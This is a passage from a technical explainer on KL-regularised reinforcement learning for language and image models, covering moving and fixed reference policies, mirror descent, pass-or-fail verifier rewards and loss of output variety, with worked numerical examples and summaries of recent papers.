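The objective behind the tilted policy uses a fixed reference. Many algorithms instead penalise each update for moving away from the latest policy, so the reference changes as the policy does. This keeps each update small and averages out errors in the estimated values, but it doesn't limit how far the policy ends up from where it started. Adding a second penalty for moving away from the original policy restores that limit.

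### How small steps add up

Write π_0 for the original policy and π_k for the policy after k updates. Let c be the coefficient on the penalty towards the latest policy, so that β still refers to a fixed reference. Each update maximises

E_π[Q_k] − c KL(π‖π_k)

where Q_k is the value of each action under π_k. By the one-step proof, the solution is π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(Q_k/c). Applying this repeatedly gives

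π_k ∝ π_0 exp( (Q_0 + Q_1 + … + Q_{k−1})/c )

Soft policy iteration with a fixed reference uses only the latest Q. With a moving reference, every past Q stays in the sum.

If there is only one decision and the reward is fixed, every Q equals r and the sum is kr, so k updates at c give exactly the tilted policy at β = c/k. In the four-response example, 25 updates at c = 5 produce the β = 0.2 policy, which answers D 94% of the time. Each update moves the policy by at most 0.018 nats, and the 25 divergences sum to 0.24 nats, but the final policy is 4.25 nats from the original.

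The total divergence is so much larger than the sum over the updates because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. While the moves are small, one update has a divergence of about V/(2c²), where V is the variance of the reward, and k updates in the same direction have a total divergence of about k²V/(2c²). Limiting each update therefore only weakly limits the whole run, including for language-model objectives that drop the fixed reference and restrict only the size of each update. The total still cannot exceed the negative log-probability of the best response under the original policy, which is 4.61 nats for D but about 255 nats for a response of 500 tokens that each had a probability of 60%.

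When there are several decisions, the values change as the policy improves. In the earlier two-token example, the fixed reference at β = 1 led to a policy that chose token a 70% of the time, with an average reward of 2.71 and a divergence of 1.19 nats. With a moving reference at c = 1 and values that count only reward, the first round gives the same policy as it did with the fixed reference, and the probability of a falls to 35%. It then rises to 86% after two rounds and 99% after three, when the average reward is 3.98 and the divergence from the original reference is 2.93 nats. The low first estimate of a's value, 0.4, is still in the sum, but later estimates outweigh it.

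### Mirror descent and natural policy gradient

This update is a case of mirror descent, an optimisation method that Nemirovsky and Yudin published in 1983. Mirror descent replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current point and subtracts a penalty for moving away from that point. For a policy, the linear approximation in each state is the expected Q, up to a weight for how often the policy visits the state. If the penalty is a KL divergence, the solution is the exponential reweighting above, with step size 1/c.

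Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021) identify the same update with the natural policy gradient, introduced by Kakade in 2002, in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. The ordinary gradient changes each response's raw score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its value minus the policy's average. In the four-response example, D has the largest advantage, 2.49, but a probability of only 0.01, so its score rises by 0.025 times the step size. B's score rises by 0.147 times the step size, though its advantage is 0.49. The natural gradient removes the factor of probability and changes each response's score by its advantage divided by c, just as the exponential update does.

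Zhan and colleagues cite a proof that the number of steps the ordinary gradient needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, whereas natural gradient methods are almost unaffected by the size of the problem. Like the theorem for soft policy iteration, these results are for policies stored as tables, and a neural network can only approximate the update.

For a single decision, the one-step proof also shows how fast the update converges. The policy after k updates maximises E_π[r] − (c/k) KL(π‖π_0), so it does at least as well on this objective as always giving the best response, y*. Dropping the policy's own divergence, which is never negative, gives

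E_π_k[r] ≥ r(y*) − (c/k) log (1/π_0(y*))

The shortfall in reward is therefore at most proportional to 1/k. After 25 updates at c = 5, the bound is 0.92 and the true shortfall is 0.06. If the gap between the best response and the rest is fixed, the shortfall eventually falls exponentially, but the 1/k bound holds however small the gap is.

### Averaging out errors

Summing past values helps when they are estimates, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of the 25 updates uses fresh reward estimates, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. The error in the sum has standard deviation 5σ, and dividing by c = 5 reduces this to σ in each response's log-weight. A single update at β = 0.2, using one set of estimates, has the same target policy, but the error in each log-weight has standard deviation 5σ. Averaging the 25 estimates first and updating once would also reduce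 it to σ. With several decisions, the estimates can't be averaged in advance because each new policy has its own values, but the moving reference averages them as training proceeds.

Vieillard and colleagues proved a general version in *Leverage the Average*. As Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate it, the gap between the optimal values and those of the policy after k updates is at most

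2/((1 − γ)k) × ( ‖Σ ε_j‖ + 2q_max + cγ log |A| )

Here ε_j is the error in the j-th round of estimates, ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry over all states and actions, q_max bounds the estimated values and |A| is the number of actions. The bound adds the errors before taking the norm, so positive and negative errors can cancel, unlike in standard bounds for methods without the KL penalty, which add the norms of the individual errors. If the errors are independent with mean zero, their contribution shrinks roughly as 1/√k, while the other terms shrink as 1/k.

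Averaging protects against noise in the reward estimates, but errors that persist across rounds accumulate along with the signal. If a reward model overrates one response by 0.5 in every round, 25 updates at c = 5 make that response's odds exp(2.5), or about 12, times as high as its true reward justifies.

Rare, large errors cause a different problem. Kitamura and colleagues simulated small mazes in which every hundredth update had an error drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Performance oscillated and failed to converge when c was small, and converged much more slowly when c was large. They address this by raising c when the measured error is large and then letting it decay. Because each Q enters the sum with weight 1/c_j, raising c makes a bad estimate count for less.

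The POLITEX algorithm (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2019) applies the sum-of-Q formula to tasks that continue forever without discounting. The usual measure here is regret, the total reward lost over T steps compared with always following the best policy. The original analysis bounded regret by a multiple of T^(3/4). *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to √T under nearly the same assumptions. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of about 32,000. The proof requires every policy to mix quickly and the estimate of the average Q to become accurate as data accumulate. The analysis also sets c in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, K. The total tilt K/c therefore grows as √K, so total movement has no limit even under this increasingly cautious schedule.

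With neural networks, an exact implementation of the formula has to store every past Q-network and run all of them for each decision. Lazić and colleagues instead train one network to approximate the average, using stored data from earlier policies. They argue that this gives a new justification for experience replay, the common practice of training on old data. Other algorithms, such as TRPO and PPO, keep each policy near its predecessor by taking approximate steps, which add their own errors to the policy update.

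### Two penalties at once

To keep the small steps and also fix where they lead, we can penalise both departures. Each update then maximises

E_π[Q] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − c KL(π‖π_k)

The rearrangement used earlier for a KL penalty with an entropy bonus turns this into a maximum-entropy objective with temperature β + c, so the solution is

π_{k+1} ∝ π_ref^(β/(β+c)) π_k^(c/(β+c)) exp( Q/(β+c) )

Now suppose there is a single decision with a fixed reward. The tilted policy π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so we can replace π_ref^(β/(β+c)) exp(r/(β+c)) with π*^(β/(β+c)). With α = c/(β+c), taking logarithms gives

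log π_{k+1} = (1 − α) log π* + α log π_k + constant

Each update multiplies the gap between log π_k and log π* by c/(β+c), up to an additive constant that normalises the probabilities. Of the two coefficients, only β affects the limit π*, while c affects only how fast the updates converge to it.

If training starts at the reference, the policy after k steps is also a tilted policy, with temperature β/(1 − α^k). The next table uses the four responses to compare this scheme at β = 1 and c = 4 with a moving reference alone at c = 5. Both take the same first step because β + c is 5 in each.

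| Updates | Moving reference only: equivalent β | Reward | KL from original | Two penalties: equivalent β | Reward | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.011 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 2.94 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.38 |

After five updates, the moving reference has reached the policy that the scheme with a fixed penalty approaches. Stopping exactly then would give the same result, but without the fixed penalty, further updates would move the reference away from that policy.

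With several decisions, the Q in the update is the soft value that includes the penalty towards the fixed reference. Zhan and colleagues prove that this value never falls in any state when the updates are exact. They also prove that the remaining error in Q shrinks by a constant factor per update, after an initial constant:

1 − (1 − α)(1 − γ)

A larger c makes each step smaller, so reducing the error takes more updates. At γ = 0.99, a tenfold reduction takes about 230 updates if c is close to zero, 460 if c equals β, and 2,300 if c is nine times β. Without a fixed regulariser, the error bound for a constant step size shrinks only as 1/k. Zhan and colleagues cite results showing that the bound again shrinks by a constant factor per update if the step size grows geometrically, which corresponds to shrinking c towards zero.

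Adding the fixed penalty also changes how errors average out, because the weight of each past estimate is multiplied by α at every update. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, analyse the version with an entropy bonus, where the fixed reference is in effect uniform. The errors enter their bound as (1 − α) Σ α^(k−j) ε_j. With α near 1, this averages over about 1/(1 − α) recent updates, which reduces noise but slows convergence. They set α to γ or to 1 − (1 − γ)², which at γ = 0.99 means averaging over about 100 or 10,000 updates. With these settings, the number of samples needed for a sufficiently accurate policy is within logarithmic factors of the theoretical minimum. The result applies to the tabular setting with a simulator that can be queried at any state, in the limit where both coefficients go to zero with their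 ratio fixed.

Not every analysis has shown that this averaging helps. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *StaQ* that in the analysis by Zhan and colleagues, estimation errors do the least damage when c is zero. That analysis bounds only the size of the error in each round, so it must cover errors that always point the same way. Davey and colleagues track the errors themselves through the updates and recover the averaging effect in the same setting.

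The fading weights also reduce the storage problem. Old Q-functions soon contribute almost nothing, so StaQ stores only the last M. According to Davey and colleagues, StaQ still converges to the optimal policy if M is large enough and the values are exact. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, a larger M improved performance up to a threshold, beyond which StaQ performed much like the version with unlimited memory.

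Repeated reweighting is harder with continuous actions. Iwaki (2025), in *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning*, built a version for simulated robots that adds a multiple of the policy's log-density to the reward. This penalizes moving away from the latest policy without having to store that policy. But the log-density terms soon became much larger than the rewards, and the robots learned poorly, a problem that isn't apparent from the equations for the exact update. Bounding those terms fixed it.

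### Resetting the reference

Language-model training can also combine fixed and moving references. Developers keep the reference fixed for a phase of training, then replace it with a copy of the current model. This reset can restart progress because it sets to zero the penalty that had balanced the reward differences, so those differences start changing the policy again.

If each phase reaches its optimum at the same β, m phases produce the same policy as a single phase at β/m from the original reference. The table shows three phases at β = 1 in the four-response example.

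| Phase | Average reward at the end | KL from the phase's own reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.41 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 0.24 | 2.97 |

In the third phase, the divergence that training software normally reports is the lowest of the three phases, but the divergence from the original model is the highest. Preserving the starting behaviour across resets therefore requires keeping the original model and measuring against it. In practice, phases usually end before the optimum, so less tilt accumulates, but resetting the reference never reverses it.

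### Accumulated tilt in image generators

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same accumulation for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Several fast methods for fine-tuning these models use a moving reference, because a fixed one gradually becomes a poor guide to the images the current model produces. The moving reference is usually a running average of the model's parameters. Averaging slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it. If, as an idealisation, each update moved the reference's log-probabilities a tenth of the way towards those of the new optimum, the tilt would grow a tenth as fast, but still without limit.

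Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in its images, using the accuracy of a text-recognition program as the reward. A reference that followed the model quickly sped up learning, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on the reward but left out the rest of the scene. A reference that followed too closely also weakened the training signal, because the log-ratio between the model and the reference shrank towards zero.

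Their method updates the reference slowly and adds a penalty towards the pretrained model, so it has the structure of the two-penalty scheme. They multiply this penalty by each image's reward, which constrains the model less on poor images than on good ones. On text accuracy, the method scored 0.92, while DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, scored 0.97. On ImageReward, a model of human preferences not used in training, it scored 0.87, the same as the pretrained model, while DiffusionNFT scored −0.81.

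That comparison changes several things at once, including the training loss. Zhu and colleagues list results for Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method, with and without the KL penalty, which isolate the penalty's effect better. Adding the penalty lowered text accuracy from 0.93 to 0.92 and raised the ImageReward score from 0.58 to 0.95. On a second task, which rewards placing the right objects in the scene, it left the task score at 0.95 and raised ImageReward from 0.44 to 1.03. On these tasks, the penalty preserved image quality with little or no loss in the trained reward.

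### When exploration dies out

A moving reference can also remove the randomness that a policy needs to learn. For a Gaussian policy and a reward of −(y − z)², each update adds 2/c to the reciprocal of the variance. With c = 20 and a starting variance of 1, each update is small, but the variance falls to 0.5 after 10 updates, 0.09 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000, so the policy approaches a single action.

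Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, prove the corresponding result for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The controller learns the dynamics while operating. If its action were always the same linear function of the state, several systems would explain the data equally well, so it has to add noise to its actions. With the latest policy as the reference and a constant penalty, the variance of this noise decays as 1/k.

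Their remedy is to temper the reference by raising the latest policy's density to a power α below 1 and renormalising before each update. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the reciprocal of the variance by α. In the example, with α = 0.9, tempering lowers the reciprocal from 1 to 0.9 and the update adds 0.1, so the variance stays at 1. Tempering is equivalent to splitting the coefficient of 20 into a penalty of 18 towards the latest policy and an entropy bonus of 2, which is the two-penalty scheme with a uniform fixed reference. For text, a penalty towards the original model is safer, because a uniform reference puts most of its probability on nonsense.

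Bhole and colleagues prove that, with tempering and known dynamics, the controller's cost converges at a constant rate and the exploration variance stays above a floor proportional to the penalty coefficient. The floor also holds when the controller estimates the dynamics as it goes, provided the data are informative enough and the updates are small. They leave open whether the floor alone makes the data informative enough.

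They then compared their method with an existing one on 44 simulated systems at equal exploration cost. Their method lowered the cost of imperfect control on nearly all of them because it explored more in directions where exploration added little cost. The existing method improved just as much when it used the same pattern of exploration. Averaging over past updates, the other difference between the two methods, changed the cost by no more than 0.6% in the standard runs. When the controllers started from a poor policy, averaging slowed early progress because the average included outdated information about how strongly costs depend on the controller's actions.

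## Tied rewards, pass-or-fail rewards and loss of variety

As the temperature approaches zero, the tilted policy concentrates on the best output if there is only one. If several tie for best, tilting leaves the odds among them unchanged, so the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to those outputs and rescaled so that their probabilities sum to 1. Ties are normal when the reward comes from a verifier, because every correct answer gets a reward of 1.

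### The filtered model

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit for pass-or-fail rewards the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on success. It gives failing responses zero probability and divides the probabilities of the others by p, the reference's success rate. Suppose a verifier passes responses C and D in the four-response example and fails A and B. Then p is 0.10, and the filtered model answers C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. We can sample from it by drawing from the reference until a response passes, which takes ten draws on average.

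Maximising reward alone doesn't lead to this policy in particular. The filtered model has an average reward of 1, but so does a policy that always answers C, or one that always answers D. The KL penalty breaks the tie. If every response of a policy q passes, then

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered) − log p

because the reference probability of a passing response is p times its filtered probability. The first term on the right is zero only when q is the filtered model, which is therefore the closest fully successful policy to the reference. In the example, its divergence is 2.30 nats, compared with 2.41 for always answering C and 4.61 for always answering D.

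The tie-break weakens at low temperatures because the objective multiplies the divergence by β. At β = 0.001, the filtered model's advantage over always answering C is about 0.0001 of reward. A difference of roughly one failure in 10,000 responses would cancel this advantage.

### Success rate and divergence

Since tilting multiplies the odds of success by e^λ when the reward is 1 or 0, the tilted policy's success rate μ is

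μ = p e^λ / (1 − p + p e^λ)

and its divergence from the reference is

KL(π*‖π_ref) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

As μ approaches 1, the divergence approaches a ceiling of −log p. This is 2.3 nats if the reference succeeds one time in ten and 6.9 nats if it succeeds one time in a thousand. We can also solve the first formula for the inverse temperature that gives a chosen success rate:

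λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p)

Dymetman works out the temperature needed for 90% success from three starting points. The table adds the divergences.

| Reference success rate | λ | β | KL at 90% success | Ceiling on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0 | ∞ (no tilt) | 0 | 0.11 |

Dymetman concludes that developers should specify the success rate they want, because the same β has very different effects on weak and strong models. Its effect also varies with the difficulty of the prompt. At β = 0.23, the best policy's success rate is 45% on a prompt where the reference succeeds 1% of the time, and 99% on one where it succeeds half the time. Using a fixed target, however, requires estimating p, which takes many samples for a hard prompt. And if the reference already succeeds 95% of the time, a 90% target makes λ negative,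 which would train the model to fail more often.

At every temperature, the tilted policy and the filtered model give successful responses the same relative probabilities. Lowering β only shifts probability from failures to successes. The total variation distance between the two policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is therefore the tilted policy's failure rate, 1 − μ.

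Dymetman proves that KL(filtered‖π*) also goes to zero as the temperature goes to zero, while KL(π*‖filtered) is infinite at every positive temperature because π* still gives some probability to failures. Any ordinary language model does too, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is also infinite, and developers can't train it by minimising that divergence. The infinite divergence matters little for the exact optimum, because at 99.9% success π* is within 0.001 of the filtered model in total variation. The practical difficulty is getting a trained network close to π*.

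### Is the target itself too narrow?

Many researchers have reported that a model's outputs become less varied after reinforcement learning. This is usually called mode collapse when the model concentrates on one or a few kinds of output. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that outputs would become less varied even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power, because the policy that maximises the objective is usually narrow.

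When β is low, a small difference in reward between two answers changes their odds enormously. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. When the rewards are equal, the odds stay as they were in the reference policy, so lowering β never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. The paper confirms this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens, where two equally rewarded tokens started and ended at odds of 15 to 1.

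The algebra is right, but whether equal rewards cause "collapse" depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. By that standard, the filtered model in the example is too narrow, because C is nine times as likely as D. Dymetman considers the same model ideal because it preserves the reference's relative odds. If C and D had been equally likely in the reference, they would have stayed so. With tied rewards, the objective preserves whatever imbalance the reference already has among correct answers. The claim that the objective is designed to collapse fits unequal rewards at low temperatures much better.

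Reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't remove the imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a penalty of β KL(π_ref‖π), the best policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Tied responses have the same denominator, so they again keep their reference odds.

### Raising the reward of rare correct answers

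GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, takes the responses in a batch whose reward is above a threshold and picks as an anchor z the one most probable under the reference. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

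The added term cancels the difference in reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. In the example at β ≈ 0.23, C is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while D's reward rises to 1.5.

| | Reference | Tilted, β ≈ 0.23 | Filtered model | MARA target, β ≈ 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails) | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B (fails) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 |
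| C (passes) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| D (passes) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Entropy | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

MARA gives up closeness to the reference to get more variety. Its target is even further from the reference than the filtered model is, although it still fails 6% of the time. For long texts, developers may not want every passing response to be equally likely. A verifier that checks only the final answer passes a nonsensical derivation that happens to end correctly, and the exact MARA target would make that derivation as likely as a good one. In practice, training adjusts only the responses that the model samples, which limits the problem.

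The clearest test of MARA used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. GX-Chen and colleagues asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, whatever the value of β. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

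This experiment supports their remedy more strongly than their explanation. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the original model. But the exact optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2 in every run, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and the optimiser must have contributed to the collapse.

The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations, with a learned reward model. The table compares MARA with RLOO, the policy gradient method it builds on. "Held-out reward" comes from a different reward model on a separate test set, and "distinct answers" counts functionally different responses.

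| | Training reward | Held-out reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

With the usual penalty, the gain in distinct answers was about one standard error, and variety of meaning was slightly lower than with RLOO. The version with the reversed penalty did better, but it also had less variety of meaning than the original model.

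The third test used models that propose drug molecules. With a fixed number of reward evaluations, MARA increased the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% across two tasks and two quality thresholds. It also found the first hundred high-scoring molecules sooner on average. The variety of the molecules' larger structural features hardly changed, which is unsurprising since MARA doesn't reward it.

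### Positive probability is not variety

Unlike GX-Chen and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output keeps a positive probability. But that probability can be too small to matter. The best policy multiplies the probability of each passing response by μ/p, which is at most 1/p. If the reference succeeds 10% of the time and produces a particular correct proof once in a million responses, the best policy produces that proof at most once in 100,000. A user who asks for a hundred answers will almost certainly not see it.

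Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, use a more practical notion, empirical support, which is the set of correct responses whose probability is above some threshold ε. They cite a theorem by Wu and colleagues that training with a pass-or-fail reward and the usual KL penalty can't add any response to this set. The tilted formula alone doesn't imply this, because with ε = 0.01 and p = 0.1, it could raise a correct response's probability from 0.005 under the reference policy to nearly 0.05. The theorem also assumes that ε is so low that responses below it won't appear in the samples drawn during training, so the barrier is that a model can't learn from correct answers it never produces.

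Lee and colleagues keep the usual penalty but multiply the reference by a guide function that favours neglected continuations. One version uses the entropy of the next-token distribution to identify these continuations, because high entropy often marks a point where several approaches are possible. If the guide function stays fixed during an update, the best policy is the tilted policy for the modified reference. They report that their method succeeds more often than the methods it builds on, with both one sample and 256 samples, on three sets of mathematics problems. They argue that removing the penalty encourages models to exploit flaws in the reward.

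### An experiment with three tokens

Dymetman built a small experiment to show what happens when a network can't represent the filtered model. Each response is three tokens long and the vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier passes the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model has randomly generated parameters, and each token can depend on all earlier ones. About 35% of its responses pass.

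The trained policy is more restricted because its third token can depend on the second but not on the first. It therefore can't represent the filtered model, in which the third token always copies the first. Dymetman trained the policy with gradient ascent on the penalised objective for 8,000 steps at each temperature, computing every average exactly over all 27 sequences, so the results contain no sampling noise.

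| λ | β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The trained policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 nats near the reference to 0.04, while its success rate rose to nearly 100%. The filtered model succeeds every time, but its entropy is about 2.0 nats. At low temperatures, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although Dymetman found another policy with the same restriction that was only 0.37 from the filtered model.

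Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models. At λ = 50, the success rate averaged 99.6% and the entropy averaged 0.23 nats. The distance from the filtered model averaged 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the closest restricted policies found.

Dymetman also fitted the restricted policy by minimising KL(filtered‖π), which heavily penalises leaving out correct sequences. The divergence was about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the low-temperature policy, but only 39% of the newly fitted policy's responses passed, barely more than under the reference. A restricted policy can't combine broad coverage with a high success rate, so using a different divergence only changes the balance between them.

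Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to this restriction, but it explains only part of it. A restricted policy passes every time only if the second token determines the first, so it can produce at most three correct sequences, one for each possible second token. For example, by copying the first token twice, it can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the same proportions as the reference. This policy would never fail and would be closer to the reference than one that produces only 000, so its penalised objective would be higher at every temperature. The restriction therefore explains the loss of six of the nine correct sequences, but the further collapse from three to one is a failure of the optimiser.

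A further test by Dymetman supports this reading. Gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed at low temperatures even when the policy was unrestricted and could represent the filtered model. Starting instead from a solution at a moderate temperature greatly reduced the collapse.

### How the optimiser loses variety

The four-response example shows how gradient ascent can do this. C and D both pass, so they have the same advantage, but the ordinary policy gradient also scales each change by the response's probability. C starts out nine times as likely as D, so its score rises nine times as fast at first. The odds of C against D keep growing as long as the policy still produces failing responses.

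Suppose we follow the exact gradient of the success rate in very small steps, with no penalty. When the success rate reaches 90%, C has a probability of 0.894 and D has 0.006. The tilted policy with the same success rate gives D a probability of 0.09. Although D is a correct answer, training has made it rarer than in the reference. At 99% success, its probability falls to 0.0013.

A KL penalty would eventually bring D back to its share under π*, but slowly, because the gradient on D's score is proportional to D's probability and the restoring force is proportional to β. Recovery is less reliable with sampled responses, because at a probability of 0.006, D appears in only about 9% of batches of 16 responses.

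*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure that the reward term creates. With tied rewards, every fully successful policy has the same average reward, so the pressure comes from the path the gradient takes. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If training treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, C's head start disappears, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, every correct outcome ends up equally likely, much as with MARA.

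*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL, which it says leads GRPO to reinforce the first successful response it finds. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation, arguing that minimising either direction of the KL divergence can recover every mode of a target if the policy is flexible enough. That is correct for a fully optimised policy, but a policy can still lose correct answers during optimisation, as even Dymetman's unrestricted policy did.

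### Success with one sample and with many

Researchers usually measure these effects with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a prompt with success rate μ,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k mostly measures how many problems the policy can solve at least occasionally. It is a poor measure of variety among correct answers, since a policy that always gives the same correct answer to each problem has a perfect score at every k.

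*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards often lowers pass@k while raising pass@1. Dymetman cites several studies with the same pattern, including some where the trained model did worse than the original at large k. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 90% of the time, and training changes these rates to 0.1% and 99%. Average accuracy rises from 47.5% to 49.6%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

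The tilted policy can't produce such a decline in pass@k. It raises the success rate on every prompt where the reference sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so pass@k rises for every k. The narrow target that GX-Chen and colleagues describe therefore can't be the cause when the reward is pass or fail. More likely causes are the limits of the network, the optimiser's path, and poor transfer from training problems to test problems. When developers drop the KL penalty, the optimiser alone also determines which of the fully successful policies training reaches.

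This helps to explain why changing the penalty might work even though it doesn't change the odds between outputs with equal rewards. Dymetman reports that Li and colleagues improved both pass@1 and pass@k by replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), grows without limit as the policy's probability of any output the reference can produce approaches zero, so it directly penalises forgetting. However, Lee and colleagues say that this penalty often leads the policy to put probability on text unrelated to the reward and brings only limited gains in pass@1.

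In some long runs, even pass@1 eventually falls. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under all five methods. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct strategies, such as different ways of solving the same problem, and found that prompting could no longer easily elicit them. Their own method prompts the model with several strategies during training and balances how fast each one improves. It beat the other methods they tested by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models.

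Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed penalty can't always prevent concentration on one strategy. If the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β, the best one gets almost all the probability, because the odds grow exponentially with the gap. This result treats each strategy's reward as fixed, but training can raise a strategy's success rate by improving how the model carries it out. Suppose two equally common strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time. Treating these rates as fixed rewards at β = 0.01 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the first. Tilting complete responses instead gives odds of only 9 to 8, because it removes the failures within each strategy. The theorem therefore describes a model that can't fix those failures, and it doesn't apply to the exact optimum for complete responses.

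Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the original model. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained the same models with the same algorithm, using as the reward either the correctness of the answer or, for sharpening, the original model's log-probability. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B finished with 66.9% accuracy when rewarded for correctness and 19.6% when rewarded for log-probability.

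Much of that gap comes from instability. Short responses tend to have higher probability, so training on log-probability drifts towards very short answers. When each run was stopped at its best point, training on correctness reached 66.8% accuracy and sharpening reached 63.5%. The difference was larger for Llama-3.2-3B, at 51.5% and 40.9%, although a version of sharpening that ignored the end-of-text token reached 45.5%. On harder competition problems, with a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, training on correctness was again consistently better. Methods that sharpened the model only at inference time did worse on these problems than ordinary sampling.

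These results count against the view that sharpening alone explains the gains. They are compatible with the filtered model, which uses information about correctness that the original model's probabilities don't contain, but produces only responses that the original model could produce. Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy with a single sample, so their comparison doesn't show whether training enabled the models to solve problems that the originals would fail even with hundreds of attempts.

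## When the reward is a flawed measure

A reward model or verifier measures something close to what people want, and tilting amplifies whatever it measures, including its mistakes. How much of the gain in reward reflects a real improvement in quality depends on how the mistakes are distributed and whether they are related to quality.

### Independent Gaussian errors

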